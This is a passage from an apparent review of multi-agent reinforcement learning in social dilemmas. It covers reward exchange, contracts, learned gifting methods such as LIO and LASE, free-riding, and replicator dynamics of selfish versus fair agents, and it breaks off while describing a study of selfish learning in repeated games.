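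In the five-player game the general level is also 0.6, because everyone benefits equally from every contribution. However, the amount an agent gains by refusing to share still depends on who pays whom. Suppose the agents form a ring in which each keeps half its reward and gives the other half to the next agent. If one agent keeps everything, only the next agent loses its stake in another's reward and stops contributing, while the other three continue. Collective return falls to 6, compared with 8 under equal division, but the non-sharer gets only 2.2 instead of 3.1. The four sharers get less on average in the ring than under equal division, but the non-sharer gains almost nothing by refusing to share.

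### Estimates for Melting Pot

A linear program can't handle a grid world with thousands of possible situations. Willis and colleagues (2025) instead looked for the largest s at which separately trained agents collected about as much in total as agents with a team reward. They used the Melting Pot worlds Harvest and Cleanup, with seven players each, and Externality Mushrooms, with five.

To make the test demanding, Willis and colleagues started with selfish agents, each keeping all its own reward. They trained one agent alone, then added others one at a time. In Harvest, groups of two to four agents preserved the apples, but groups of five to seven depleted them. Once the group was complete, they lowered s in steps and continued training the same agents for 9,000 episodes at each step. They repeated the process with five random seeds, then used a statistical test to find the largest s at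 which total reward was not significantly below the highest measured.

| World | Total reward just above the level | Total reward at the level | Estimated self-interest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 295 (s = 0.33) | 540 (s = 0.29) | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Cleanup | 4,173 (s = 0.29) | 4,613 (s = 0.25) | 0.25 to 0.29 |
| Externality Mushrooms | – | – | None, as sharing did not help |

Agents in both Harvest and Cleanup therefore had to give away at least about 70 per cent of their rewards. They had less reason to share in Externality Mushrooms. Eating a mushroom that benefits everyone makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent eventually gains from it.

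The evidence that Cleanup requires more sharing than Harvest is weak. Willis and colleagues treated a result as significantly worse if its p-value was below 0.1, and the Cleanup result at s = 0.29 had a p-value of 0.06. With the more usual cut-off of 0.05, the estimated level would be 0.29 to 0.33 in both worlds.

The estimates also depend on how well the agents learn. In Harvest, seven agents with a team reward collected less than one agent did alone. Willis and colleagues note that all seven would have been better off if six had stayed in an empty corner while the seventh harvested and shared its apples. "Fully cooperative" here means the result this learning method achieves with a team reward, which can be well below the best possible result.

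In a further experiment, Willis and colleagues began with agents that had only trained alone. These agents learned to cooperate even when s was slightly above the estimated level, though more slowly. The estimated level therefore indicates how much sharing a group needs to escape selfish behaviour, and a group without selfish habits may need less. In both worlds, the agents did best at the estimated level, and better than with a team reward. Willis and colleagues suggest that keeping more of its own reward helps an agent learn which of its actions paid off. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues also found that every environment needed some reward exchange for good results.

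Willis and colleagues gave all the agents in a run the same s, so their experiments don't show what happens when one agent keeps its reward. Their advice to train at the self-interest level leaves little margin if one agent doesn't share. In a seven-player version of the public goods game where the self-interest level is 0.29, a single non-sharer would lower the sharers' threshold to about 0.25, so sharers at s = 0.28 would stop contributing.

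A recording from Cleanup suggests that a non-sharer could also do harm by reducing the reward of an agent that cleans the river. Before the exchange, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode and left once apples appeared. After training with the exchange, one of them became a full-time cleaner that ate no apples and got all its reward from the others' transfers. If one of six equally productive harvesters kept all its apples, the cleaner would lose a sixth of its reward. The cleaner could itself stop sharing without directly reducing anyone else's reward, since it has no apples to share, but it would then have more reason to leave the river and harvest.

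### What a binding agreement has to provide

The self-interest level assumes that the agents have already committed to the exchange. Besides legal contracts and self-executing code, Willis and colleagues (2023) suggest securing this commitment through reputation, or by having each agent submit a program that plays on its behalf and can inspect the other programs before the game begins.

Being able to enforce an agreement doesn't give an agent a reason to accept it. In Chicken, for instance, a player that expects its partner to cooperate can earn 4 by defecting, so it has no reason to accept an exchange under which both cooperate and it receives 3. The same is true of the fifth agent in the public goods game if it expects the other four to share at s = 0.5 without it.

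One solution is to let any agent veto the whole agreement. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) studied contracts that specify transfers for particular actions or outcomes. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept. Otherwise, everyone plays the original game. In the five-player game, the contract could require any agent that doesn't contribute to transfer 0.5 of its reward, divided among the others. Contributing lowers an agent's own reward by only 0.4, so all five contribute and each earn 2, and no transfers are made. If one agent refused the contract, it would earn 0, and so would the other four.

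This solution works only if the other four agents can't sign a contract without the fifth. If the fifth refused, the four would have good reason to sign one anyway, because they would earn 1.4 each, and the agent that refused would then earn 2.4. The rules must therefore prevent smaller agreements, even ones that would benefit everyone who signed them.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, examine this difficulty in a model where people first decide separately whether to take part, and only those who do can bargain. The Coase theorem holds that voluntary agreements lead to efficient outcomes if enforcement costs nothing. Dixit and Olson found that outcomes in their model could range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, and that very small transaction costs could eliminate the efficient outcome. They propose a form of coercion to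 restore efficiency.

In the five-player game, any group of two or more participants does best if all its members agree to contribute. An agent therefore gains 0.4 by staying out if at least two others take part. If agents don't randomize their choices, the only stable outcome with any contributions has two participants. They earn 0.2 each and the three outsiders earn 1.2 each, so the collective return is 4, compared with 10 if all five contribute. Neither participant leaves, because the other would then stop contributing. In an experiment on Dixit and Olson's game, Hong and Lim (2016) also found that outcomes fell short of full efficiency, though by less than the theory predicts, particularly in larger groups.

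Christoffersen and colleagues prove that every equilibrium without empty threats maximises the group's total reward if only one agent proposes contracts, every agent has a veto, and the choice of contracts is wide enough. But the proposer can take the entire gain, because the others will accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than refusing. In the five-player game, it could charge each of them 2 for signing and end up with 10 while they get nothing. If more than one agent can propose, total reward is no longer guaranteed to be maximised.

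They also trained groups of two, four and eight selfish learners with contracts in five games, including Cleanup and Harvest. Total rewards were almost always higher with contracts than without them. The main exception was two-agent Harvest, where the agents had enough space to stay out of each other's way. These results are weaker evidence about whether every agent would agree to sign. While the agents were learning which contracts to propose and accept, the most successful method used the responses of only two agents besides the proposer at a time. In a group of eight, this made a contract much easier to pass than if all seven others had a veto.

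The agreement must also last, because an agent that can leave the exchange whenever it likes gains immediately by keeping its reward. Christoffersen and colleagues contrast contracts with gifting, which has the same weakness because agents may hand over reward at any step but make no prior commitment. Gifting can't change a game's equilibria, and selfish learners that could give gifts still did badly in most of the games tested.

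Whoever enforces an exchange also needs to know what each agent earned. In a simulation, the environment transfers rewards automatically, so an agent cannot break the contract. Agents with different owners could under-report their rewards. At s = 0.5, an agent that declares only half its reward hands over a quarter of its full reward and keeps three quarters. If the other four share honestly, its outside stake is 0.5, exactly two thirds of its own stake. If it hides any more, it does better by refusing to contribute, although it still appears to be sharing. A contract based on actions does not require measuring rewards, but someone has to observe who contributed.

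The enforcer must also know what the agents agreed to. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) addresses this by having language-model agents negotiate and sign written contracts, which range from formal to natural language. In its bargaining tests, the agents did poorly in asymmetric settings. Equal exchange is also harder in such settings, since agents that earn more have more to lose by sharing.

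## Agents that learn how much to share

In a reward exchange, the designer fixes what proportion of its reward each agent keeps. If agents learn this proportion instead, each has an immediate reason to keep more. Suppose all five players in the public goods game contribute and give away half their rewards. An agent that cuts its giving from 50 to 40 per cent of its reward gains 0.2 in the same round, and it can keep gaining by giving less until it gives nothing.

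Giving away reward benefits the giver only if it changes what the recipient does. When a selfish player contributes, it loses 0.4 and each co-player gains 0.6. If one co-player gives it between 0.4 and 0.6 for contributing, both do better than if the selfish player had refused. The gift must depend on the contribution, since a recipient that gets the same gift either way still gains 0.4 by refusing. The giver must also learn that such gifts benefit it, even though it loses the reward immediately and the recipient may need many updates to change its behaviour.

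### The Sharer's Dilemma

Belzner, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *The Sharer's Dilemma in Collective Adaptive Systems of Self-Interested Agents*, studied gifts that don't depend on the recipient's behaviour. Each agent chooses an action and an amount g to give away, which the other n − 1 agents divide equally. With environment reward r_i, agent i's utility is

u_i = r_i − g_i + (sum of the other agents' gifts) / (n − 1).

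The agents were producers in two simulated markets. In the simpler one, agent i produces an amount a_i between 0.1 and 4 and earns

r_i = a_i / (total production)^ξ,

where ξ is a random number between 2 and 4. When ten agents produce equal amounts, each can raise its own reward by producing more, but the total reward falls. At ξ = 2, the ten earn 1 between them if they all produce the minimum and 0.025 if they all produce the maximum. In the other market, the price falls along an S-shaped curve as production rises.

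The agents used the cross-entropy method, a form of random search. Each agent has one normal distribution for its production and another for its gift, and repeats these steps 100 times:

1. It draws 100 pairs of production levels and gifts, raising negative gifts to zero and capping each gift at its current reward.
2. It combines its draws with those of the other agents and calculates its own utility for each combination.
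3. It keeps the best quarter and moves the mean and standard deviation of each distribution halfway towards theirs.

Belzner and colleagues ran groups of 10, 50 and 100 agents and varied how many of them could share. The rest, the defectors, gave nothing but still received gifts. Total utility rose with the number of sharers, more strongly in larger groups. In the Schelling diagrams, defectors earned more than the sharers in the same group. Belzner and colleagues conclude that sharing is itself a dilemma, because others can exploit an agent that shares, but an agent that defects may also lower its own return.

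The diagrams plot the utilities of sharers and defectors against the total number of sharers. Defecting reduces that number by one, so an agent's gain from defecting is a defector's utility at k − 1 sharers minus a sharer's utility at k. As in the five-player game, this is different from the gap between the two types within a group.

It is also puzzling that the agents shared at all, because under the utility formula, giving away one more unit always lowers the giver's utility by exactly one unit. The search method would produce gifts even if every agent did best by keeping everything, though Belzner and colleagues describe the sharing as emergent. The mean of the gift distribution starts at zero and can't fall below it, because the agent raises negative gifts to zero before updating. The standard deviation can't fall below 0.2, so at least half of an agent's draws are positive. In the simpler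 market, ten agents that produce the minimum earn 0.1 each, so at least 30 per cent of draws are large enough to give away the agent's entire reward.

These accidental gifts could give agents some reason to restrain production. Agents can't give more than they earn, so each receives more when its co-players earn more. But this incentive is weak in large groups. With n equal producers sharing a fixed proportion of their rewards, restraint benefits a producer only if each keeps less than ξ/n of its rewards, which is 2 to 4 per cent in a group of 100. If the mean gift stays near zero, agents that draw their gifts at random keep at least about half. This incentive therefore doesn't seem to explain why sharing helped most in the largest groups.

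### Gifting as an action

In *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lupu and Precup (2020) let reinforcement learners decide when to give reward to others. Ten agents played Harvest using Q-learning with neural networks. Agents could fire one beam that divided a gift of 1 equally among any agents within range, and another that removed an agent for 25 steps. The paper tested three rules for where the gifts came from. Under the zero-sum rule, the giver lost 1. Under the second rule, each agent had a budget of 40 per episode that it could only give away. Under the third, each agent added 1 to its gift budget for every two apples it collected.

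Agents almost stopped giving under all three rules, even when gifts were not deducted from their own reward. Lupu and Precup explain that each agent does best by accepting the others' gifts and spending its own time collecting apples.

Zero-sum gifting still helped during training. Groups without gifts and groups with budgets over-harvested between about episodes 1,500 and 3,500, and their returns collapsed. The zero-sum groups avoided this and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes sooner. This seems to be largely a side effect of exploration. Early in training, agents often chose actions at random, so they sometimes gave gifts by accident and lost reward if anyone was in range. They could prevent this loss by removing nearby agents first, which taught them to aim the removal beam. They later used the beam to keep the number of harvesters low.

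When Lupu and Precup disabled both beams, all the groups eventually over-harvested, although the zero-sum groups did so more slowly. They take the delay as a sign that gifts had also encouraged restraint for a time. The agents couldn't tell one another apart, so they couldn't favour those that gave something back. Lupu and Precup argue that lasting reciprocity would require a way to identify cheaters. They did not test their learners against co-players that never give.

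*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) proposes a more limited role for gifts. Agents use them during training to lower the risk of cooperating, which makes selfish agents more likely to reach a prosocial equilibrium. This suits a Stag Hunt, but in the five-player game selfish learners would gradually go back to refusing when the gifts stopped.

### Payments that anticipate the recipient's learning

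A learner with an action for giving reward has trouble discovering what its gifts achieve. It tries to maximise reward within an episode, but a gift changes the recipient's behaviour in later episodes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, dealt with this by making the recipient's learning part of the giver's calculation. Their agent, LIO, has an ordinary policy and a separate payment function, which decides how much to pay each co-player based on the payer's observation and the co-players' actions. Training repeats four steps:

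1. The agents play an episode and make payments.
2. Each recipient updates its policy using its environment reward plus the payments.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its payment function to increase its environment reward in the second episode, minus a penalty for what it paid in the first.

For the last step, the payer multiplies two slopes: how much the recipient's policy changes with the payment, and how much the payer's own reward changes with that policy.

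Yang and colleagues work this out for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner −3. Defecting always gains a player 1. If its partner pays it p_C for cooperating and p_D for defecting, its gradient towards cooperation is proportional to

p_C − p_D − 1.

Its cooperation is always worth 2 to the partner, so the partner learns to raise p_C and lower p_D. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents end up cooperating.

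In this proof, and in the experiment that tested it, agents weren't penalized for giving reward. The other experiments included the penalty, with a weight of only 0.0001 in Cleanup, but the reward an agent gave still wasn't deducted from its own. LIO agents therefore added reward to the game instead of redistributing it, unlike the five-player agent, whose 0.4 has to come out of its own reward.

Yang and colleagues also paired a LIO agent with a selfish learner that couldn't make payments. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected and paid the selfish learner to cooperate, so the payer was the free-rider. If the LIO agent had paid just over 1 from its own reward, it would have ended up with about −1. The selfish learner would have ended up with about −2, roughly what it would get under mutual defection.

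Yang and colleagues found a similar result in an uneven version of Escape Room, where a LIO agent could leave only if a selfish learner took a penalty of 1 to pull a lever. The pair came close to the best possible total reward of 9, but the selfish learner's average reward was below the 0 it would have earned by staying still. After learning to pull the lever, it explored too little to discover that the LIO agent's incentives no longer always made up for the penalty. Yang and colleagues warn that agents could misuse the incentive function to exploit others.

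In the ordinary Escape Room, groups of two and three LIO agents came close to the best possible totals. Policy-gradient learners that could give reward as an action succeeded in only some runs. In two-agent Cleanup, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate nearly all the apples and gave the cleaner reward.

Yang and colleagues used three scripted agents to test which behavior the apple-eating agent rewarded. One cleaned, another fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste, and the third only moved around the river. At several points in training, the apple-eating agent rewarded the successful cleaner much more than the one that missed. After 40,000 episodes, it was rewarding misses too. Its training partner had by then become a reliable cleaner, so the apple-eating agent probably had little reason to keep distinguishing hits from misses. A selfish learner that joined at this point could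 collect rewards without cleaning.

*D3C* (2020) casts doubt on how much the Cleanup result shows. It reports that ordinary selfish actor-critic learners also did well in this simplified version, where agents can't turn around and apples grow back quickly, whereas Yang and colleagues had found that they did poorly. *D3C* also points out that LIO needs access to the other agents' policies and returns. Yang and colleagues tested a version that estimates the policies instead. It solved Escape Room more slowly and still needed to know what the other agents observed and earned.

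### Gifts based on a co-player's effect on the giver

Kong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, object that LIO's payments change the original game by adding reward. In their method, LASE, every gift comes out of the giver's reward. The agent learns to estimate Q, its own future reward given what every agent does, and to predict each co-player's actions by imagining what that co-player sees. It then gives co-player j the proportion

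w_j = [Q − Q̄_j] / [(N − 1) × (highest Q − lowest Q)].

Here Q is the estimate for the actions the agents took. Q̄_j is the average estimate over j's possible actions, weighted by how likely the giver thought each one was. The highest and lowest values are also taken over those actions. If w_j is negative, j gets nothing. A co-player therefore receives a gift when its action is better for the giver than the giver expected.

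LASE agents train their policies on their rewards after gifts, but they don't adjust w to increase those rewards, so their giving doesn't fade as it did in Lupu and Precup's experiment.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LASE agents cooperated about 93 per cent of the time, compared with the 83 per cent that Kong and colleagues' simplified update equation gives for the same payoffs. LASE groups came close to the maximum total reward in grid versions of Stag Hunt and a snow-clearing game, and did well in Coins and Cleanup. In an eight-agent Cleanup, LASE groups collected a reward of 56.5, compared with 20.8 for inequity-averse groups, 1.3 for LIO and 0.1 for selfish learners. Kong and colleagues suggest that LIO did badly partly because someone has to set the scale of the rewards it gives other agents by hand for each game.

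In a further test, one LASE agent played four-agent Cleanup with three co-players that don't give: a scripted cleaner, a scripted apple collector and an agent that acted at random. The LASE agent gave the most to the cleaner and the least to the collector.

In another test, one LASE agent trained with three selfish learners. Its gifts led one of them to clean, while the LASE agent and the other two collected apples. When Kong and colleagues replaced the LASE agent with one trained to maximise the group's total reward, that agent did all the cleaning and earned nothing. The two groups earned similar totals, so gifts protected the prosocial agent without lowering the collective return. But the two selfish collectors in the LASE group still free-rode, since they neither cleaned nor paid the cleaner.

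### The reward for being unpredictable

LASE's comparison with expectations also makes it exploitable. Suppose four agents in the five-player game always contribute and follow LASE's gift rule. The fifth is a selfish learner that contributes with probability p, which the others predict correctly. If one-round rewards replace Q, each of the four gives the learner (1 − p)/4 of their reward when it contributes and nothing when it refuses. Each of them earns 2 when everyone contributes, so the learner then receives 2(1 − p) in total.

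| How often the selfish learner contributes | It earns | Each of the other four earns |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2.40 | 1.40 |
| 40% of rounds | 2.72 | 1.52 |
| 80% of rounds | 2.40 | 1.80 |
| Always | 2.00 | 2.00 |

A selfish learner that takes the others' predictions as given contributes more whenever the gift exceeds the 0.4 it loses by contributing, so it settles at a contribution rate of 80 per cent. If it could learn how its behaviour changes their predictions, it would do better to contribute only 40 per cent of the time, because less reliable co-players get larger gifts and one that always contributes gets none.

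Kong and colleagues tested a simpler version of LASE that assumes every action is equally likely. In the five-player game, this version would always give a contributor an eighth of each co-player's reward. The selfish learner would receive 1 for contributing, however reliable it was, and would do best to always contribute. In Kong and colleagues' experiments, the simpler version gave away more reward than full LASE but performed almost as well, so predicting co-players' actions mainly made the gifts smaller.

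### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Some recent methods adjust how much an agent values the group instead of how much it gives. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), each agent calculates one gradient for its own return and another for the collective return, then combines them at every update, which amounts to an altruism weight that can change during training. The test environments include versions of Cleanup and Harvest in which some agents start closer to the waste or the apples than others. In the five-player game, however, neither gradient changes when a co-player starts to free-ride, so a rule based only on them would leave the agent as exploitable as an altruist with a fixed weight.

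In *History Matters* (2026), two Q-learners took turns deciding whether to help each other, with ten turns each per episode. Without payments, both learned to refuse. When they could transfer reward directly to each other, they learned to pay for help, and both helped on every turn. With only two agents, no third party could benefit from the help without paying.

*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) studies how an agent that learns only from its own reward can maintain cooperation, resist exploitation and lead a defecting co-player to cooperate.

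### Who pays the contributors

Making gifts depend on behaviour stops a consistent free-rider from collecting them, if the giver can recognise cooperation. But the free-rider can still use the public good, and conditional gifts raise the question of who should reward the others for contributing.

If one agent in the five-player game doesn't contribute but gives four selfish learners just over 0.4 each for contributing, it ends up with nearly 0.8. That is better than the 0 it would earn if nobody contributed, but each learner gets about 1.8. Like the two apple collectors in the LASE experiment, every agent would therefore prefer somebody else to hand out the rewards.

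In larger groups, a single agent can't profit by paying another to contribute. When ten players split the same benefit, a contributor loses 0.7 and each co-player gains only 0.3, so at least three agents would have to share the payment. Once three do, the others gain by letting those three pay, which is the problem that Dixit and Olson found with voluntary agreements.

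## How selfish learners spread, and where cooperation tips

In the groups examined so far, agents change their behaviour but keep their objectives. Some training schemes also change which objectives are present in the population. For example, a designer might train a population for a while, then replace the agents that earned the least reward with copies of those that earned the most. If the copies keep the objectives of the originals, selfish agents become more common whenever they earn more than prosocial ones.

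Cooperation can decline because prosocial agents learn to stop contributing or because copying replaces them with selfish agents. Either decline can have a tipping point, beyond which it continues by itself. To restore cooperation, the designer has to bring prosocial agents back if they were replaced, whereas those that stopped contributing are still there but have to learn to contribute again.

*Preference Evolution, Two-Speed Dynamics, and Rapid Social Change* (Sandholm, 2001) presents an economic model in which players quickly learn to act on their preferences, while natural selection slowly changes how common each preference is. Selection depends only on the game's payoffs, just as copying in the calculations below depends only on environment rewards. Guilt and envy affect an agent's behaviour but don't count towards its success.

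### The replicator equation

The standard model of copying is the replicator equation. If y is the share of selfish agents and the rest are of one prosocial type, then

dy/dt = y(1 − y) × (average earnings of selfish agents − average earnings of prosocial agents).

The factor y(1 − y) is zero when all agents are of the same type, because copying then changes nothing. In one unit of time, a rare type that earns 1 more than the others multiplies by about 2.7. The number of rounds of copying in that unit depends on how strongly the scheme favours high earners.

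Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, contrast copying, which requires an agent to know what others do and earn, with reinforcement learning, which requires only the agent's own experience. They consider it often unrealistic to assume that people know one another's payoffs. However, a designer who trains a whole population usually does know the agents' payoffs.

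### Altruists have no threshold

If a very large population forms groups of five at random and all its prosocial agents are unconditional altruists, an average of 4(1 − y) of an agent's co-players contribute. A selfish agent therefore earns 2.4(1 − y) on average, and an altruist earns 0.4 less. This gap does not depend on y, so selfish agents spread from any starting share.

The ratio of selfish agents to altruists grows in proportion to e^(0.4t). Selfish agents take ln(99)/0.4, or about 11.5, units of time to go from 1 per cent of the population to half, and another 11.5 to reach 99 per cent.

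Average earnings fall steadily from 2 towards 0, and selfish agents' earnings fall too. They earn 2.4 while they are rare but only 1.2 when they make up half the population, which is less than everyone earned at the start. Agents still copy the selfish type because they compare the two types' earnings at the same moment.

Within a mixed group, a free-rider earns 1 more than each contributor, but across the population the gap is only 0.4, because each altruist adds a contributor to its own group and so altruists' groups contain more contributors on average. If agents copied only members of their own group, the gap of 1 would apply and selfish agents would go from 1 per cent to half of the population in 4.6 units of time. The population-wide gap is larger in smaller populations, because a selfish agent can't have itself as a co-player. With N agents in total, it is 0.4 + 2.4/(N − 1), which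 is 0.48 in a population of 30.

Copying and learning also differ in how fast they start. Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024), in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy-gradient learner changes its scores for each action in the same way that the replicator equation changes the shares of types. But the learner must then convert those scores into probabilities, which slows it further when one action is rare. By Russell and colleagues' equation, an agent takes about eight times as long to raise its probability of refusing from 1 to 50 per cent as from 50 to 90 per cent. For the share of selfish agents under copying, the ratio is only about two.

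### Fair agents that know who is in their group

We now replace the altruists with fair agents that contribute only if their group contains few enough free-riders. As with guilt and envy, the number they tolerate depends on their coefficients. We assume for now that they know how many selfish agents are in their group and all contribute whenever that number is within their tolerance.

Fair agents with no tolerance contribute only in groups without a selfish agent. A selfish agent always earns 0, because its presence stops the others from contributing. A fair agent earns 2 if all four of its co-players are fair, which happens with probability (1 − y)⁴, and 0 otherwise. Fair agents therefore earn more on average, so selfish agents become rarer from any starting share below 100 per cent.

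This protects an established group of fair agents well, but does little to help a few fair agents in a selfish population. The selfish share takes about 6.6 units of time to fall from 50 to 1 per cent, but about 1,440 units to fall from 90 to 50 per cent. When 90 per cent of agents are selfish, a fair agent has a one in 10,000 chance of meeting four other fair agents.

Agents that tolerate one free-rider still contribute when there is a single selfish agent in the group. A selfish agent earns 2.4 if all its co-players are fair and 0 otherwise, so its average is

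2.4(1 − y)⁴.

A fair agent earns 2 with four fair co-players and 1.4 with three, so its average is

2(1 − y)⁴ + 1.4 × 4y(1 − y)³.

Subtracting the fair agent's average from the selfish agent's leaves

(1 − y)³ × (0.4 − 6y).

Selfish agents earn more than fair ones when their share of the population, y, is below 0.4/6, or one fifteenth, and less when it is above. The population therefore settles at one fifteenth selfish, or about 6.7 per cent. A selfish agent gains 0.4 when its type is rare, but as the type spreads, it more often meets another selfish agent, and then nobody in the group contributes. In the stable mixture, about 71 per cent of groups have no selfish agent, 25 per cent have one, and 4 per cent have more than one and produce nothing. Both types earn 1.82 on average, 9 per cent less than agents earn in an all-fair population.

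The same calculation works for higher tolerances.

| Free-riders tolerated | Stable share of selfish agents | Average earnings at that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2.00 |
| 1 | 6.7% | 1.82 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.19 |
| 3 | 78% | 0.27 |
| 4 (altruists) | 100% | 0 |

Tolerance keeps more groups working at any given share of selfish agents, but it also allows that share to grow. Once copying has finished, the least tolerant population does best. The ranking is reversed in a single group with one permanent free-rider, where agents with no tolerance lose everything and altruists still earn 1.4 each.

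The protection can also weaken without any selfish agents present. In a population of fair agents, an unconditional altruist earns 2 like everyone else, so copying doesn't favor fair agents over altruists, and the altruists' share can rise by chance. Suppose a fraction *a* of the population are altruists and the rest are fair agents with no tolerance. A selfish newcomer then earns 2.4*a* on average, because only the altruists in its group contribute. If *a* is above five sixths, the newcomer earns more than the 2 that the others earn, and selfish agents can invade.

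Regular arrivals of selfish agents would slow this drift, since fair agents refuse to contribute beside them, while altruists still contribute and end up worse off. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* mentions a comparable result for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When players imitated successful strategies and occasionally changed strategy at random, the population cycled indefinitely between cooperative and uncooperative phases.

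### Slow reactions create a tipping point

Real learners need time to discover that a co-player is free-riding and then to learn to stop contributing, and the free-rider profits in the meantime.

Suppose each group stays together for a fixed period, after which copying takes place and new groups form. Fair agents with no tolerance contribute for the first part of the period, a fraction f, and then withdraw if the group contains a selfish agent. During the first part, selfish agents earn 0.4 more than fair ones, as they would with altruists. During the rest, fair agents earn 2 in all-fair groups and everyone else earns 0. Selfish agents do better over the whole period if

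0.4f > 2(1 − f)(1 − y)⁴.

| Part of the period before fair agents withdraw | Selfish agents spread if their share is above |
|---|---|
| 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 5% |
| More than 83% | 0% |

When fair agents react slowly, there is therefore a tipping point in the share of selfish agents, above which they take over and below which they die out. There is no such tipping point when fair agents react at once. If fair agents need more than five sixths of the period to react, a single selfish newcomer in a large population gains enough to spread. A designer can protect fair agents by speeding up their reaction or by lengthening the wait before copying.

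The reaction may well be slow. If a fair agent with α = β = 0.6 has three contributing co-players and one free-rider, its gradient towards refusing to contribute is only 0.1, a quarter of a selfish learner's. It responds faster as the other fair agents withdraw.

The outcome is different if groups change every round and agents can't recognise one another. A fair agent can then react only to how often its co-players contribute on average. With α = β = 0.6, it keeps contributing as long as they contribute more than 83 per cent of the time. A few selfish agents hardly change this average, so the fair agents behave like altruists and selfish agents earn 0.4 more. The selfish agents' share rises from 1 per cent to one sixth in about 7.5 units of time. Every fair agent's gradient then turns towards refusing, and contributions collapse throughout the population.

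As the share of selfish agents gradually passes one sixth, cooperation collapses rapidly. Everyone then earns 0, so copying no longer favours either type, even though five sixths of the agents are still fair. Removing the selfish agents would not restore cooperation, because universal refusal is an equilibrium for fair agents too. An observer who tracked only the share of selfish agents would not notice the collapse.

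### When altruism pays

The altruists in the five-player game lose to selfish agents because their contributions don't change what anyone else does. In some other games, a selfish partner responds to an altruist in a way that benefits the altruist.

Bester and Güth (1998), in *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, asked when evolution would favour altruistic preferences among people who act rationally on their preferences. They found that the answer depends on whether people's actions are *strategic complements* or *strategic substitutes*. More effort by one player makes effort more worthwhile for the other if their actions are complements, and less worthwhile if they are substitutes.

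Take two agents that each choose an effort, and suppose each earns

own effort × (1 + partner's effort − own effort).

A selfish agent does best by setting its effort to half of (1 + its partner's effort), so two selfish agents each choose 1. An altruist with w = 1/3 chooses 0.5 + 0.75 × its partner's effort. When paired with a selfish agent, the altruist settles at 1.4, and the selfish agent responds by raising its own effort to 1.2. Two altruists each choose 2. The table gives the earnings for each pairing.

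| | With a selfish partner | With an altruistic partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish agent earns | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Altruist earns | 1.12 | 2.00 |

In a mixed pair, the altruist earns less than its selfish partner. But with either type of partner, an altruist earns more than a selfish agent would in its place, so altruists spread from any starting share under the replicator equation.

*Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* describes Bester and Güth's result in terms of positive externalities, where one agent's action raises the other's payoff. It adds that later work by Bolle and by Possajennikov extended the model to show that spite can be stable when actions lower the other's payoff. But positive externalities alone are not enough, since altruists still lose in the five-player game, where contributions benefit everyone. In Cleanup, the efforts of different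 cleaners can even be substitutes.

### Why it matters whether preferences are visible

In the effort game, the altruist profits only because its selfish partner responds to it. If the partner can't tell which type it has met and expects another selfish agent, it keeps its effort at 1. The altruist then chooses 1.25 and earns about 0.94, less than the payoff of 1 that selfish agents earn with one another, so altruists can no longer spread when they are rare.

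*Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games* (Possajennikov, 2004) examines this difference in large populations whose members meet in random pairs, learn strategies that suit their preferences, and reproduce according to their payoffs. Only efficient outcomes can be stable when players know each other's preferences, and only equilibria of the underlying payoff game can be stable when they don't. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) reaches similar results for these two cases and also covers players who sometimes see their opponent's preferences.

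These papers study pairs, but the same contrast appears in the five-player game. Fair agents can keep everyone contributing if they have no tolerance and know who is in their group. When fair agents can respond only to average behaviour, selfish agents spread until contributions collapse. The game's only equilibrium for selfish players is that nobody contributes.

When players have partial information about each other's preferences, stability depends on the kind of information. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya found that a strict equilibrium, in which any player would lose by changing its choice alone, can become unstable if players occasionally see each other's preferences with certainty, however rarely this happens. For example, newcomers might act like everyone else except when they recognise each other, and then cooperate. They would lose nothing in most encounters and gain in a few. Pardo (2017)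 showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that all strict equilibria remain stable if each signal reveals almost nothing, no matter how often players receive one.

Fair agents with no tolerance resemble these newcomers, but they face a harder task because they play in groups of five. If they make up 1 per cent of a population, a fair agent has a one in 100 chance of meeting another in a random pair, but the chance that all four co-players in a group of five are fair is one in 100 million.

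A learning agent usually has to infer a co-player's objective from its behaviour. Behaviour identifies a selfish co-player only after it has had opportunities to free-ride, so how long the agent takes to learn this matters as much as whether the information is available.

### How long to wait before comparing learners

*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues, 2021) measured how the length of learning affects which type of agent spreads. Pairs of agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player could give up 1 unit of payoff to give its partner 2. Each agent's strategy set its probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. At every learning step, an agent tried a slightly different strategy and kept the change if it improved the agent's objective.

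McAvoy and colleagues compared a selfish learner, which responds only to its own payoff, with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. This rule switches between two aims, usually trying to raise the players' total payoff when their payoffs are close and putting more weight on reducing the difference when they are far apart.

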